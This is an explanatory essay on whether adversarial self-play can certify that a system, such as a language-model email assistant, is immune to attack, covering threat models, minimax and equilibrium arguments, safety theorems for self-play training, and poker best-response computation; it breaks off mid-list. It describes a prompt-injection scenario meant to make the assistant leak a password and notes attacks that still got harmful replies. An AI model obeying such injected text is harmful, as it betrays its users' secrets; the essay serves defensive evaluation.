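# Can adversarial training between competing AI systems certify that a solution is immune to attack?

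## What would it mean to certify that a solution is immune to attack?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning system harder to attack. An attacker, often an AI system, produces inputs meant to make another system, the defender, fail. The defender then trains on those inputs until they no longer make it fail. In self-play, attacker and defender learn at the same time, each against the other's current or past versions. The solution under attack may be a trained model such as a chatbot or an image classifier, a policy for playing Go, a computer program or a proposed answer to a question.

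Suppose such a contest has run for weeks and the attacker no longer wins. Whether this guarantees security depends on who the attacker was, what the rules allowed and who scored the contest.

For example, a company might use a language model as an email assistant and give it access to an employee's mailbox, where one old message contains a password. The assistant reads incoming mail, drafts replies and sends them, and it must never send the password to an outsider. An attacker can email the employee text that the assistant may mistake for an instruction, which is called prompt injection. If the password leaves the mailbox as a result, the attacker has caused a breach.

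### The rules of the contest

The threat model is the stated list of what an attacker may do, know and change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides it into goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the assistant example, the attacker's goal is to get the password into an outgoing message. The attacker's capabilities might be ten emails of at most 5,000 characters each, with no access to the company's servers. For knowledge, the guide follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence should be designed as if the attacker knows exactly how it works, and should depend only on the secrecy of something easy to replace, such as a key. The attacker may therefore have a full copy of the assistant and lack only the password.

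Someone who phones the employee and poses as the IT department may well obtain the password, but that is not a breach under this threat model, because nobody claimed that the assistant would prevent it. The restriction is needed because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a claim of security without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Attack success rates (here, the share of attempts that cause a breach) also depend on the threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing them across different threat models. An assistant that fails against 2% of emails from strangers may be weaker than one that fails against 10% of emails from people who have studied a copy of it.

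A judge also has to decide whether a breach occurred. The judge may be a person, a second model, or a program that searches outgoing mail for the exact password. Such a program would miss an altered version of the password, and the contest would be recorded as a win for the defender. Any guarantee based on the contest is therefore subject to the judge's mistakes. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a reward model, which scores responses, as the judge, so they claim safety only as that model judges it.

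In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. The password contest is zero-sum if a leak scores +1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender, and the reverse when the password stays secret. The assistant's whole job fits this model less well. An assistant that ignores all mail never leaks anything, so its developers also have to reward useful replies, which an attacker may not care about. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) makes the general point that attacker and defender in language-model safety have different aims that are not exactly opposed. Liu and colleagues restore much of the opposition by also rewarding their attacker when it provokes the defender into refusing a harmless request.

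### Finding no breach and proving that there is none

At the end of the contest, the developers can truthfully report that this attacker found no breach in the attempts it made. They would like to report that no allowed attacker can cause one. A single working email would refute that stronger claim, because it covers every attempt the threat model permits, including those nobody has thought of.

Software engineers faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) asked how anyone could know that a computer's multiplication circuit worked. The circuit multiplied two 27-bit integers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications. Each took tens of microseconds, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which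 ones, so users needed every one to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to the remark, which is that a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying all of them. The assistant's threat model is finite too, since the emails have a maximum length. But even with only lower-case letters and spaces, there are more than 10^7,000 different messages of 5,000 characters, which is too many to test. Gaps in testing are also more dangerous here than they were for the multiplier, because an attacker looks for the inputs that the tests missed, whereas nobody chose the multiplier's numbers out of malice.

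Searching for failures with an attacker is still a far better test than running random trials. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million such trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a capable adversary may find it directly. If that adversary fails, they argue, there is strong evidence that bad luck alone will not make the system misbehave. This evidence does not rule out a successful attack by a better adversary.

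An attack can also fail although a breach exists because the attacker may have run out of time or its designers may have chosen poor settings. Some defences spoil the signal that guides an attack but leave the weak points in place. For image classifiers, this signal is the gradient, which gives the direction of change that raises the error fastest. A defender trained against one attacker has learned to beat that attacker in particular, so Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the attack used in training is likely to overstate robustness. They ask instead for adaptive attacks, which are designed or trained against the specific defence being tested. Even if an adaptive attack fails, the most one can say about weak points is that "a specific attack was unable to find any", as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) write in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

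### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a checkable argument that no attack within the threat model causes a breach, or that breaches stay below a stated rate. Dijkstra concluded that such an argument is impossible while the mechanism remains a black box, and that one has to reason from its internal structure. Sometimes this is easy. If engineers move the old message to a place that the assistant cannot read, and no other copy of the password exists, a short argument from the design covers every possible email, and nobody needs to run an attack. It is harder when the solution must handle the secret and its behaviour comes from millions or billions of trained parameters.

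*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness for neural networks, defines a verification procedure as an algorithm that takes a model, an input and a bound on the attacker's changes, and either certifies the input or does not. A deterministic procedure never certifies an input for which a breach exists, while a probabilistic one has a small chance α of doing so, say 0.1%. The survey also calls a procedure complete if a breach exists whenever it fails to certify an input. An incomplete procedure may fail to certify an input even when no breach exists, because its reasoning is too coarse.

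Certificates therefore differ in how much they promise, and it pays to ask three things of any claim.

| Question | Stronger claim | Weaker claim |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does it cover? | Every mailbox the assistant could meet | The particular mailboxes that someone checked |
| How sure is it? | No allowed attack works | No allowed attack works, with probability at least 1−α |
| Which attacks does it cover? | Any email of any length | Emails within the stated limits |

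The last row has no strongest option, because every certificate holds only within some threat model, even one that covers every input with full certainty. On the first row, Carlini and colleagues note that proofs for neural networks usually cover only a specific set of examples, so they do not treat these proofs as equal to proofs in cryptography.

The probability attached to a certificate can refer to different things. Cohen and colleagues build a classifier that labels an image by majority vote over many copies of it, each with random noise added. If one label wins by enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image below a computed size can alter the answer. Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so the procedure estimates them by sampling, and the estimate can be wrong. An α of 0.1% means that sampling error may produce a wrong certificate 0.1% of the time, not that attackers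 succeed at that rate.

A language model adds another source of chance because it can reply differently to the same email each time. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender language model against each other, distinguishes a guarantee that responses are safe on average from a guarantee that every response is safe. The difference matters a good deal for a password. If a certificate limits the chance of a leak to one in 10,000 per attempt, an attacker who can make 10,000 independent attempts still has up to a 63% chance of getting the password.

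### The objective behind adversarial training

The idea of training on attacks took shape in image recognition. Researchers had found that tiny alterations, often invisible to people, could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a cheap way to compute such alterations and added the altered pictures to the training data. They described the procedure as minimising the worst-case error, and also as learning to play a game against an adversary. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim into the form that most later work uses:

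$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The input $x$ is a picture and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes the threat model allows. A common choice for $\mathcal{S}$ is every change that moves no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The loss $L$ grows as the output of the model, whose parameters are $\theta$, gets further from $y$. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on one picture, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over pictures and labels drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The defender's training looks for the $\theta$ that makes this average as small as possible. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker chooses $\delta$ after $\theta$ is set, and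 knows the finished model.

For the email assistant, let $x$ be a mailbox with a task, $y$ the proper handling of it, $\delta$ the planted emails and $\mathcal{S}$ the limit of ten short messages. Let the loss be 1 if the password leaks and 0 otherwise, and suppose the assistant is deterministic. The bracket then equals 1 for every mailbox on which some allowed set of emails would work, and the whole expression is the share of such mailboxes. If that share is zero, no allowed attack works on mailboxes drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, except possibly on a set with probability zero. If it is 0.001, one mailbox in a thousand is open to attack, and an attacker who can choose which mailbox to attack will target a vulnerable one.

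Mądry and colleagues stress that a small value of this objective is a guarantee by definition, since it bounds the loss for all allowed changes at once. They also concede that one can never be certain that a given attack finds the worst of them. Training has to put some actual attack in the place of the maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step in the direction that the gradient indicates; Mądry and colleagues took many small steps from random starting points. If the attack arrives at a change $\hat\delta$, the damage it has missed is the attacker's gap:

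$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;-\;L(\theta,x+\hat\delta,y)\ \ge\ 0$$

A training log records only the second term. When that term falls to nearly zero, the log looks the same whether the defender has become safe or the attacker has become bad at finding the remaining weaknesses.

Self-play now applies the same idea to language models. In the method of Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it more deceptive, the defender answers, and a reward model scores the exchange to train both roles. The attacker can write any text, rather than only make small changes to a picture, so the true maximum is much harder to determine.

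### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Game theory has standard terms for how good a strategy is when the opponent can adapt. Write $u(a,d)$ for the probability of a leak when the attacker uses strategy $a$ and the defender strategy $d$. The attacker wants this number high and the defender wants it low. A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent, so for the attacker it is

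$$a_{\text{best}}(d)\in\arg\max_{a}\,u(a,d).$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies $(a^*,d^*)$ from which neither side gains by changing its own. For every alternative $a$ and $d$,

$$u(a,d^*)\ \le\ u(a^*,d^*)\ \le\ u(a^*,d).$$

Exploitability is how much worse a strategy does against its best response than an optimal strategy would. In the form that *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives for a single player's strategy, adapted to the leak probability, it is

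$$e(d)=\max_{a}u(a,d)-u(a^*,d^*).$$

Suppose, for example, that the assistant has time to inspect either the body of an email or its attachment, and planted text succeeds wherever the assistant does not look. If it always inspects the body, the attacker's best response is to use the attachment, and the password leaks every time. If it chooses by coin toss, the attacker can make the password leak at most half the time. At equilibrium both sides toss coins, and $u(a^*,d^*)$ is one half. Exploitability is therefore one half for always inspecting the body and zero for the coin toss.

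Yet the coin-tossing assistant reveals the password in half of all attacks. Zero exploitability means that no other strategy would give the defender a better worst case, but immunity requires that no attack succeed even in the worst case. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium gives safe responses, but their theorem relies on an assumption about the rewards that this game does not satisfy.

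Measuring exploitability also depends on how strong the attacker is. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes the practical method, which is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it. Freezing the defender turns the contest into an ordinary single-player learning problem, because the attacker's target no longer changes during training as it does in self-play. But unless the attacker finds the true best response, the measured exploitability will be too low, aside from sampling error.

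## When does an equilibrium prove that no attack succeeds?

The coin-tossing assistant is at equilibrium and leaks the password in half of all attacks, yet Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium in their game gives safe responses. These claims can both be true because an equilibrium guarantees the defender only the value of the game, and the two games have different values.

### The minimax theorem

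John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved the theorem behind this idea. Take a zero-sum game in which each player has finitely many options and may choose among them at random. With $u(a,d)$ as the probability of a breach, as before,

$$\min_{d}\max_{a}u(a,d)\;=\;\max_{a}\min_{d}u(a,d)\;=\;v.$$

In the left expression, the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker responds, knowing the defender's probabilities but not which move the defender will randomly draw. In the middle expression, the attacker commits and the defender responds. Responding is never worse than committing, so in any game the middle expression is at most as large as the left one. Von Neumann showed that the two are equal when both players may randomise. MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem* calls the common number $v$ by its usual name, the value of the game.

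An equilibrium defence holds every attack, including untried ones, to at most the value of the game. Equilibrium therefore implies immunity only if that value is zero, and any proof of immunity from equilibrium has to show that it is.

Suppose a guard can watch only one of the two doors to a warehouse, and a burglar who tries the other one gets in. The table gives the burglar's chance of success.

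| | Guard at left door | Guard at right door |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar tries left door | 0 | 1 |
| Burglar tries right door | 1 | 0 |

If the guard stands at the left door with probability $p$, the burglar succeeds with probability $1-p$ on the left and $p$ on the right, and will choose the door with the larger probability. The guard minimizes that larger probability by choosing $p=\tfrac12$, which makes it one half. A burglar who tries the left door with probability $q$ gets in with probability at least $\min(q,1-q)$ whatever the guard does, and this is largest at $q=\tfrac12$, where it is also one half. So $v=\tfrac12$, and the best possible guard loses half the time. If the players can't randomize, there is no equilibrium, because whoever commits to a door first always loses to an opponent who knows the choice.

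Practice will not improve this guard, so the owner can lower the value only by changing what the guard can do. If the guard can also bolt both doors, the value falls to $v=0$ and every equilibrium defence stops every break-in. Such a defence must bolt the doors with certainty, because otherwise the burglar would have some chance of finding an open door unwatched.

Bolting the doors also keeps out deliveries, so suppose the guard loses $c$ by bolting and 1 from a break-in. Count the guard's losses as the burglar's gains, so that the game stays zero-sum. A guard who bolts with probability $b$ and otherwise tosses a coin has an expected loss of $\tfrac{1-b}{2}+bc$. If $c$ is below one half, the guard should always bolt, and there are no break-ins at equilibrium. If $c$ is above one half, the guard should never bolt, and the burglar gets in every other night on average. Developers set the equivalent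 of $c$ when they decide how heavily to penalise a language model for refusing requests.

### Classifiers and the need to randomise

Von Neumann's theorem covers games with finitely many options. Prompts and replies of bounded length meet this condition, although there are enormously many of them. For image classifiers, continuous pixel values and parameters create infinitely many options, so the theorem does not apply, and some infinite zero-sum games have no value.

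Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that, for classifiers with two labels, no equilibrium exists if neither side randomises and the attacker incurs even a small penalty for altering pictures. Such an attacker alters only the pictures near the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, and moves them to the other side. This leaves a strip along the boundary with no pictures of one kind. The defender then does best to relabel the strip, but once it does, the old attack is no longer the best one, so neither side ever stops changing its strategy.

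*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) drops the penalty and lets both sides randomise. It proves that, for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, it no longer matters which side commits first, as in von Neumann's theorem. Both sides then have strategies that are as close to equilibrium as one likes.

Their motivating example is similar to the two doors. Half the data lies at 0 on a line and has the label −1. The other half has the label +1 and is split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move each point by at most 1. One classifier assigns +1 only to points left of −½, and another only to points right of ½. Against either classifier alone, the attacker can force an error on every point. If the defender picks a classifier by coin toss, the attacker has to guess which way to move the points at 0 and is wrong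 half the time. The attacker can still force errors on all the outer points by moving them to 0, where both classifiers assign −1, so the error rate drops only to three quarters.

That is an equilibrium among mixtures of these two classifiers, and the defender is wrong on three quarters of the data. This error rate depends on which classifiers the defender may use. A classifier that always answered +1 would be wrong on only half the data. No classifier or mixture can do better, because the attacker can move every point to 0, where the two labels are equally common. So no equilibrium in this game makes the defender immune, however many classifiers are available.

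### The theorem of Liu and colleagues

For language models, Liu and colleagues obtain a much better value by giving the defender something like the bolted doors. The attacker sends a prompt and the defender replies. A reward model scores the exchange −1 if the reply is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. Liu and colleagues prove that at any Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt.

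The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that $D^*$ gives an unsafe reply to some prompt $y_0$, which scores −1.
2. An attacker who sent $y_0$ every time would bring the average score down to −1. Because $A^*$ is a best response to $D^*$, it does at least as well for the attacker, so $V(A^*,D^*)\le -1$.
3. Now consider a defender $D^0$ that refuses every request. Refusals are safe and score zero, so $V(A^*,D^0)\ge 0$.
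4. The defender could therefore gain by switching from $D^*$ to $D^0$. At equilibrium neither side can gain by switching, so no such $y_0$ exists.

The theorem requires only that the attacker could have sent $y_0$, even if the equilibrium attacker never does. It therefore also covers prompts that appear nowhere in the training data.

The theorem can protect a real model only if four conditions hold. The first is that training reaches an equilibrium. In an appendix on the theorem's scope, Liu and colleagues say it concerns the safety of an equilibrium and is "not a guarantee of convergence to one". Competitive training can fail to converge for several reasons.

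The theorem also holds near equilibrium, when neither side can improve its average score by more than $\delta$, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so its average is at least $-\delta$. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could switch to it and gain at least $1-\delta$, which exceeds the assumed limit of $\delta$. However, $\delta$ has to bound the gain from every possible prompt, including those that training never produced. A single undiscovered unsafe prompt therefore puts the two sides far from equilibrium, even if the training scores have been flat for weeks.

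The judge must also be right, and the attacker must be free to send any prompt, because step 2 uses an attacker who switches to $y_0$ and repeats it. Even then, the guarantee covers only a single prompt and a single reply, not an attacker who works towards a harmful answer over several messages.

Finally, the defender must be able to refuse everything and score at least zero for it. Liu and colleagues argue that this fits common practice, since most reward models rate both harmlessness and helpfulness and would therefore score a blanket refusal as safe but low quality. The email assistant that could inspect only the body or the attachment had no option to refuse everything, and neither did the guard before the doors had bolts.

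### Replies chosen at random

The proof assumes the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but language models usually draw their replies at random. For a defender that randomises, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least zero, and many of the replies could still be unsafe.

Suppose there are two prompts. Prompt A is a harmful request, and the best reply is a refusal, which scores 0. Prompt B has a helpful and safe answer that scores +1 and an unsafe answer that scores −1. The attacker always sends A. The defender refuses A, and would choose between the two answers to B with equal probability. The attacker gains nothing by switching to B, because both prompts give an average score of 0. The defender cannot do better on A, and would gain nothing by improving on B, because the attacker never sends it. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though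 the defender would give an unsafe reply to B half the time.

One half is the worst case under these scores. Let $w$ be the average score at equilibrium, $s$ the highest score available for a safe reply to some prompt, and $q$ the probability of an unsafe reply to it. The attacker must not gain by switching to this prompt, so $s(1-q)-q\ge w$, which gives

$$q\ \le\ \frac{s-w}{s+1}.$$

With $s=1$ and $w=0$, the bound is one half. If the judge never gave a safe reply more than 0.1, the bound would be about 9%. If the defender could earn the top score on every prompt, $w$ would equal $s$ and the bound would be zero. But when a refusal scores zero, $w$ stays at zero if refusal is the best reply to even one prompt.

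Developers can make a model deterministic by having it always pick the most likely next word. Liu and colleagues do this in their safety benchmarks, although they train with random sampling. But the deterministic model follows a different strategy from the one used in training. A model that was slightly more likely to answer B unsafely than safely might now answer it unsafely every time.

The appendix to *MAGIC* contains the same criticism and a theorem that avoids the problem. The theorem replaces Nash equilibrium with subgame perfect equilibrium, a standard concept for games in which one player moves after seeing the other's move. The defender must give a best response to each prompt, whether or not the attacker ever sends it. This rules out the coin toss on B in the example, because the helpful answer is strictly better.

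The theorem assumes that every prompt has a refusal or another safe fallback that scores at least zero. It also assumes that some reply attains the highest possible score, which is automatic when the set of replies is finite. For a given prompt, let $M$ be that highest score. A best response must average $M$, so it can't give positive probability to any reply that scores less. Because the fallback scores at least zero, $M$ is at least zero too, so every reply the best response might give is safe in the judge's sense.

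This is the guarantee one would want for a password, but the proof never uses the attacker. It assumes that the defender responds optimally to every prompt, and such a defender is safe whoever it trained against. The hard part is meeting that assumption. *MAGIC* acknowledges that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models. Instead, it alternates between training the defender against a frozen attacker and training the attacker against a frozen defender, starting from 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests that the attacker rewrites. The defender therefore practises on the prompts that the attacker produces. Its replies to all other prompts will be optimal only if it generalises well enough, which the theorem assumes.

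### When the defender may not refuse

Both proofs depend on a reply that is always available and always safe, such as a refusal. But developers discourage refusals of harmless requests, which may remove that option.

*MAGIC* uses a penalty. The defender gains 1 point if its reply is safe and loses 1 point if it is unsafe. It also gains half a point if it correctly chooses whether to refuse or answer, and loses half a point if it chooses wrongly. Adding the two scores gives the following totals.

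| Original request | Defender's reply | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1.5 |
| Harmful | Safe reply that is not a refusal | +0.5 |
| Harmful | Unsafe answer | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +1.5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +0.5 |
| Harmless | Unsafe answer | −0.5 |

Refusing a harmless request scores one point less than answering it safely, but the total is still positive, so refusal still works as a fallback. Every safe reply scores above zero and every unsafe one below, but only because safety carries more weight than correct refusal. If the weight on refusal were 1.5 instead of 0.5, refusing a harmless request would score −0.5 and giving an unsafe answer to it would score +0.5. The unsafe answer would then count as safe under the theorem. The bolted doors example had a similar threshold, at a penalty of one half.

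Liu and colleagues also add and subtract points for safety and refusal in their training, so the same condition on the weights applies. But when they relate the theorem to their training method, they describe a game with firm rules, in which a valid defender "must not refuse benign queries", and state that the guarantee carries over unchanged. The proof does not carry over as written, because the defender in step 3 breaks this rule by refusing everything. Step 2 may have a similar problem, since the rules also require the attacker to remain able to produce harmless prompts, while the proof has it send $y_0$ every time.

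One could repair step 3 with a different defender, one that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one safely. Such a defender exists in principle if each prompt is clearly harmful or harmless and each harmless one has a safe answer. But unlike a model that refuses everything, which is trivial to build, this defender must never misjudge a request under attack, and that is roughly what the training was supposed to achieve. Suppose the available models cannot distinguish some harmful prompt from a harmless one. A strict ban on refusing harmless requests forces them to answer the harmless prompt, so they answer the harmful one too. If that answer is unsafe, the attacker can hold every permitted defender to −1. The game may still have an equilibrium, but the defender there is unsafe. Under such a ban, the theorem therefore needs the additional assumption that some permitted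 defender is always safe.

### The attacker's gap

None of the theorems gives a tester a way to recognise an equilibrium. After training, the tester has a fixed defender $d$, an attacker $\hat a$, and a record of how often $\hat a$ succeeded. The attacker's gap, which the previous section defined for a single picture, can also be written for breach rates:

$$\max_{a}u(a,d)\;=\;u(\hat a,d)\;+\;\Big[\max_{a}u(a,d)-u(\hat a,d)\Big].$$

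The worst-case breach rate is, by definition, the measured rate plus the gap. A certificate therefore requires a proof that the gap is at most some number $G$, which would show that the worst case is at most the measured rate plus $G$. Without such a proof, the worst case could be anywhere between the measured rate and 100%.

Suppose the warehouse guard watches the left door 70% of the time, and the only burglar always tries the left. Break-ins then happen on 30% of nights, which looks better than the 50% that optimal play allows. But a burglar who tried the right door would succeed 70% of the time, 40 percentage points above the observed rate. The guard's exploitability, measured against the value of the game, is 20 points. Better training could remove those 20 points, but no strategy can guarantee a break-in rate below 50%.

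At an equilibrium the gap is zero, because the attacker is by definition using a best response. So to show that training has reached an equilibrium, one must first show that no better attack exists. Liu and colleagues report that their defender's success rate in training settled near 100%, and they take this as a sign that training moved towards the safe region, but that figure is only the measured term. In their own tests, single-prompt attack methods not used in training still got harmful replies from the trained models, which suggests that the gap was well above zero.

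The judge's mistakes add to this. If every attack causes breaches that the judge misses at most a fraction $\eta$ of the time, the true worst-case rate is at most the judged rate plus the gap plus $\eta$. Attackers will also look for breaches the judge misses, so $\eta$ has to hold for the replies that attacks provoke, not just on average over ordinary replies.

In one simplified setting the best attack is known, so the gap can be calculated. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) studies a fixed classifier with two labels, where the attacker and the defender can each shift the picture by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker can choose a different shift for each picture, but the defender does not know the original picture and must draw its shift from the same distribution every time. The main assumption is that the decision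 boundary is flat within a distance of $2\varepsilon$ of every picture.

The attacker's best move is then a single step of length $\varepsilon$ straight towards the boundary, whatever the defender does. The defender's best reply is a shift that keeps as many pictures as possible on the correct side after that step. If several shifts are equally good, the defender may choose among them at random. Pal and Vidal prove that this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. They present the defence as a form of randomised smoothing, but note that always using one of the best shifts is just as good. The guard had to choose at random because the burglar would exploit a predictable choice, but this attacker makes the same move against every defence, so the defender gains nothing by randomising.

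If the best shift protects a share $\varphi$ of the pictures, the breach rate at equilibrium is $1-\varphi$. This rate can be anything from 0 to 100%. Pal and Vidal point out that when $\varphi=0$, the attacker wins on the entire dataset.

Pal and Vidal also tested an approximation of the defence on small networks that each told two handwritten digits apart, scoring the results as if the networks' boundaries were flat. Averaged over all pairs of digits, accuracy was 71.2% against the one-step attack and 94.0% against projected gradient descent, a popular attack that takes many small steps. A tester who ran only projected gradient descent would have reported a breach rate of 6.0%, which is 22.8 percentage points below the worst case of 28.8%. The gap was 22.9 points on pictures of clothing. These gaps can be calculated only because Pal and Vidal had proved that no attack beats the one-step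 attack. Their proof applies to the flat approximation, and a stronger attack may exist where a real network's boundary curves close to a picture.

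## Which opponents can prove that there is nothing left to find?

In a few settings besides the one Pal and Vidal studied, an attacker's failure proves that a better attacker would also fail. This happens when the attacker computes an exact best response or uses a search method that cannot miss a breach.

### Solving poker

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. Each player holds two private cards and shares up to five public ones. Researchers measure results in milliblinds per hand, where a milliblind is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets. A program that immediately folds every hand loses 750 milliblinds per hand, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50.

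The dealer has an advantage, but the players swap positions after every hand, so the value of the game is zero over a pair of hands. Even a perfect strategy loses many individual hands and guarantees only that no opponent can beat it on average.

Computing the best response to a program's fixed strategy shows how far the program falls short of this. The calculation starts from the points where a hand can end. For each pair of cards the attacker might hold, it computes how likely the defender is to have reached that point with each possible pair, and from that how much the attacker wins on average. It then works back towards the start of the hand. Where the attacker acts, it takes the action with the highest value, and where the defender or the deck acts, it adds up the values of the branches. The attacker can't see the defender's cards, so it must choose one action for all the hands the defender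 might hold. The value at the start of the hand is the most that any opponent could win on average.

The game has $9.17\times10^{17}$ states, and visiting each of them once would take about ten years at three billion states per second. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes an algorithm that cuts this to 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors. The algorithm visits each public situation (the bets and cards that both players can see) once and evaluates all of the attacker's possible private hands there together, so it looks up the defender's strategy only once for all of them. It also sorts the hands by strength to avoid comparing every pair, and merges situations that differ only in the names of the suits. None of these shortcuts is an approximation, so the result is exact apart from rounding.

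They then measured programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, was exploitable for 300 milliblinds per hand. A version of Hyperborean that lost to Rockhopper by about 3 milliblinds was exploitable for only 135. PULPO, which won a separate event that rewarded winning the most from the other entrants, was exploitable for 399.

Training scores could mislead in the same way. Designers had built most of these programs by solving a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical. Johanson and colleagues followed two such strategies through training. Exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose again.

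Bowling, Burch and colleagues did not use the simplification in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), an extended version of a 2015 paper. Their algorithm plays against itself and records, at every decision point, how much better each action would have done than the strategy it used. This difference is called regret, and the algorithm then chooses actions with more regret more often. After 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, it produced a program called Cepheus. The exact best response to Cepheus wins 0.986 milliblinds per hand.

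Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a person could not reliably detect so small a flaw. They imagine someone who plays the best response without error for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day. That makes about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over this lifetime has a standard deviation of

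$$\frac{5{,}000}{\sqrt{61{,}000{,}000}}\approx 0.64\ \text{milliblinds}.$$

With an expected win of 0.986 milliblinds, the player would still have about a 6% chance of finishing behind. The bound comes from the best-response calculation, so it does not depend on any such match.

Bowling and colleagues also had Cepheus play older programs, and the results show how little even a nearly perfect opponent reveals about a program's weaknesses. The figures are losses in milliblinds per hand.

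| Program | Loss to its best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

Against Cepheus, the 2009 version of Hyperborean looks slightly better than the 2008 version, but its worst case is far worse. An equilibrium strategy is a best response to another equilibrium strategy but usually not to a flawed one, because it isn't designed to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. A defender that loses little to an optimal player may therefore still lose heavily to an opponent that targets its specific weaknesses.

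### When the best response is out of reach

In no-limit hold'em, players choose their own bet sizes, and the competition version has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, could not compute an exact best response to programs for this game, so they built local best response, an attacker that needs less computation.

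The attacker can query the defender's strategy. After each of the defender's actions, the attacker uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the defender might hold. It then picks the action that would earn the most if the defender either folded immediately or stayed in with no further betting. Because the attacker plays legal poker, it can't win more on average than the true best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the defender's exploitability, apart from sampling error.

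The top three programs in the 2016 competition finished within 24 milliblinds per hand of each other. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-place programs and two older entrants. Their attacker won more than 3,180 milliblinds per hand from each of the four, over four times what a program would have lost by folding every hand.

When local best response fails to win, however, that is very little evidence that a program is strong. Lisý and Bowling tested a fifth program that distinguished every hand but had planned for only a few bet sizes. When local best response could use only those sizes, it lost 536 milliblinds per hand, although an exact best response under the same restriction would have won 90. When Lisý and Bowling allowed it 56 bet actions in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 milliblinds per hand from the same program.

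### A learner against a solver

Poker has finitely many situations, so a computer can in principle check them all. A physical system such as a pendulum has infinitely many states, but a solver can sometimes use the system's equations to rule out a breach in all of them.

In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020), Chang, Roohi and Gao train controllers that keep systems balanced. For a pendulum that a motor holds upright, the state $x$ is the angle and its rate of change, and $x=0$ means upright and still. They aim to prove that the controller returns the pendulum to $x=0$ from every state in some region. Simulations can test only a sample of these states.

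Engineers prove stability with a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that behaves like energy. It is zero at the balance point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves:

$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ and }\ \dot V(x)<0\ \text{ for all } x\neq 0.$$

Here $\dot V$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the system moves under the controller. If such a function exists, a system that starts close enough to the balance point must settle there. A starting region is safe if it consists of all states with $V$ below some level and lies entirely inside the area where the conditions hold. The system can't leave this region because $V$ would have to rise.

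Finding a suitable $V$ is difficult, and Chang and colleagues turn the search into a contest between a learner and a falsifier:

1. The learner proposes a controller and a neural network for $V$. It adjusts both by gradient descent to reduce violations of the conditions on a sample of states.
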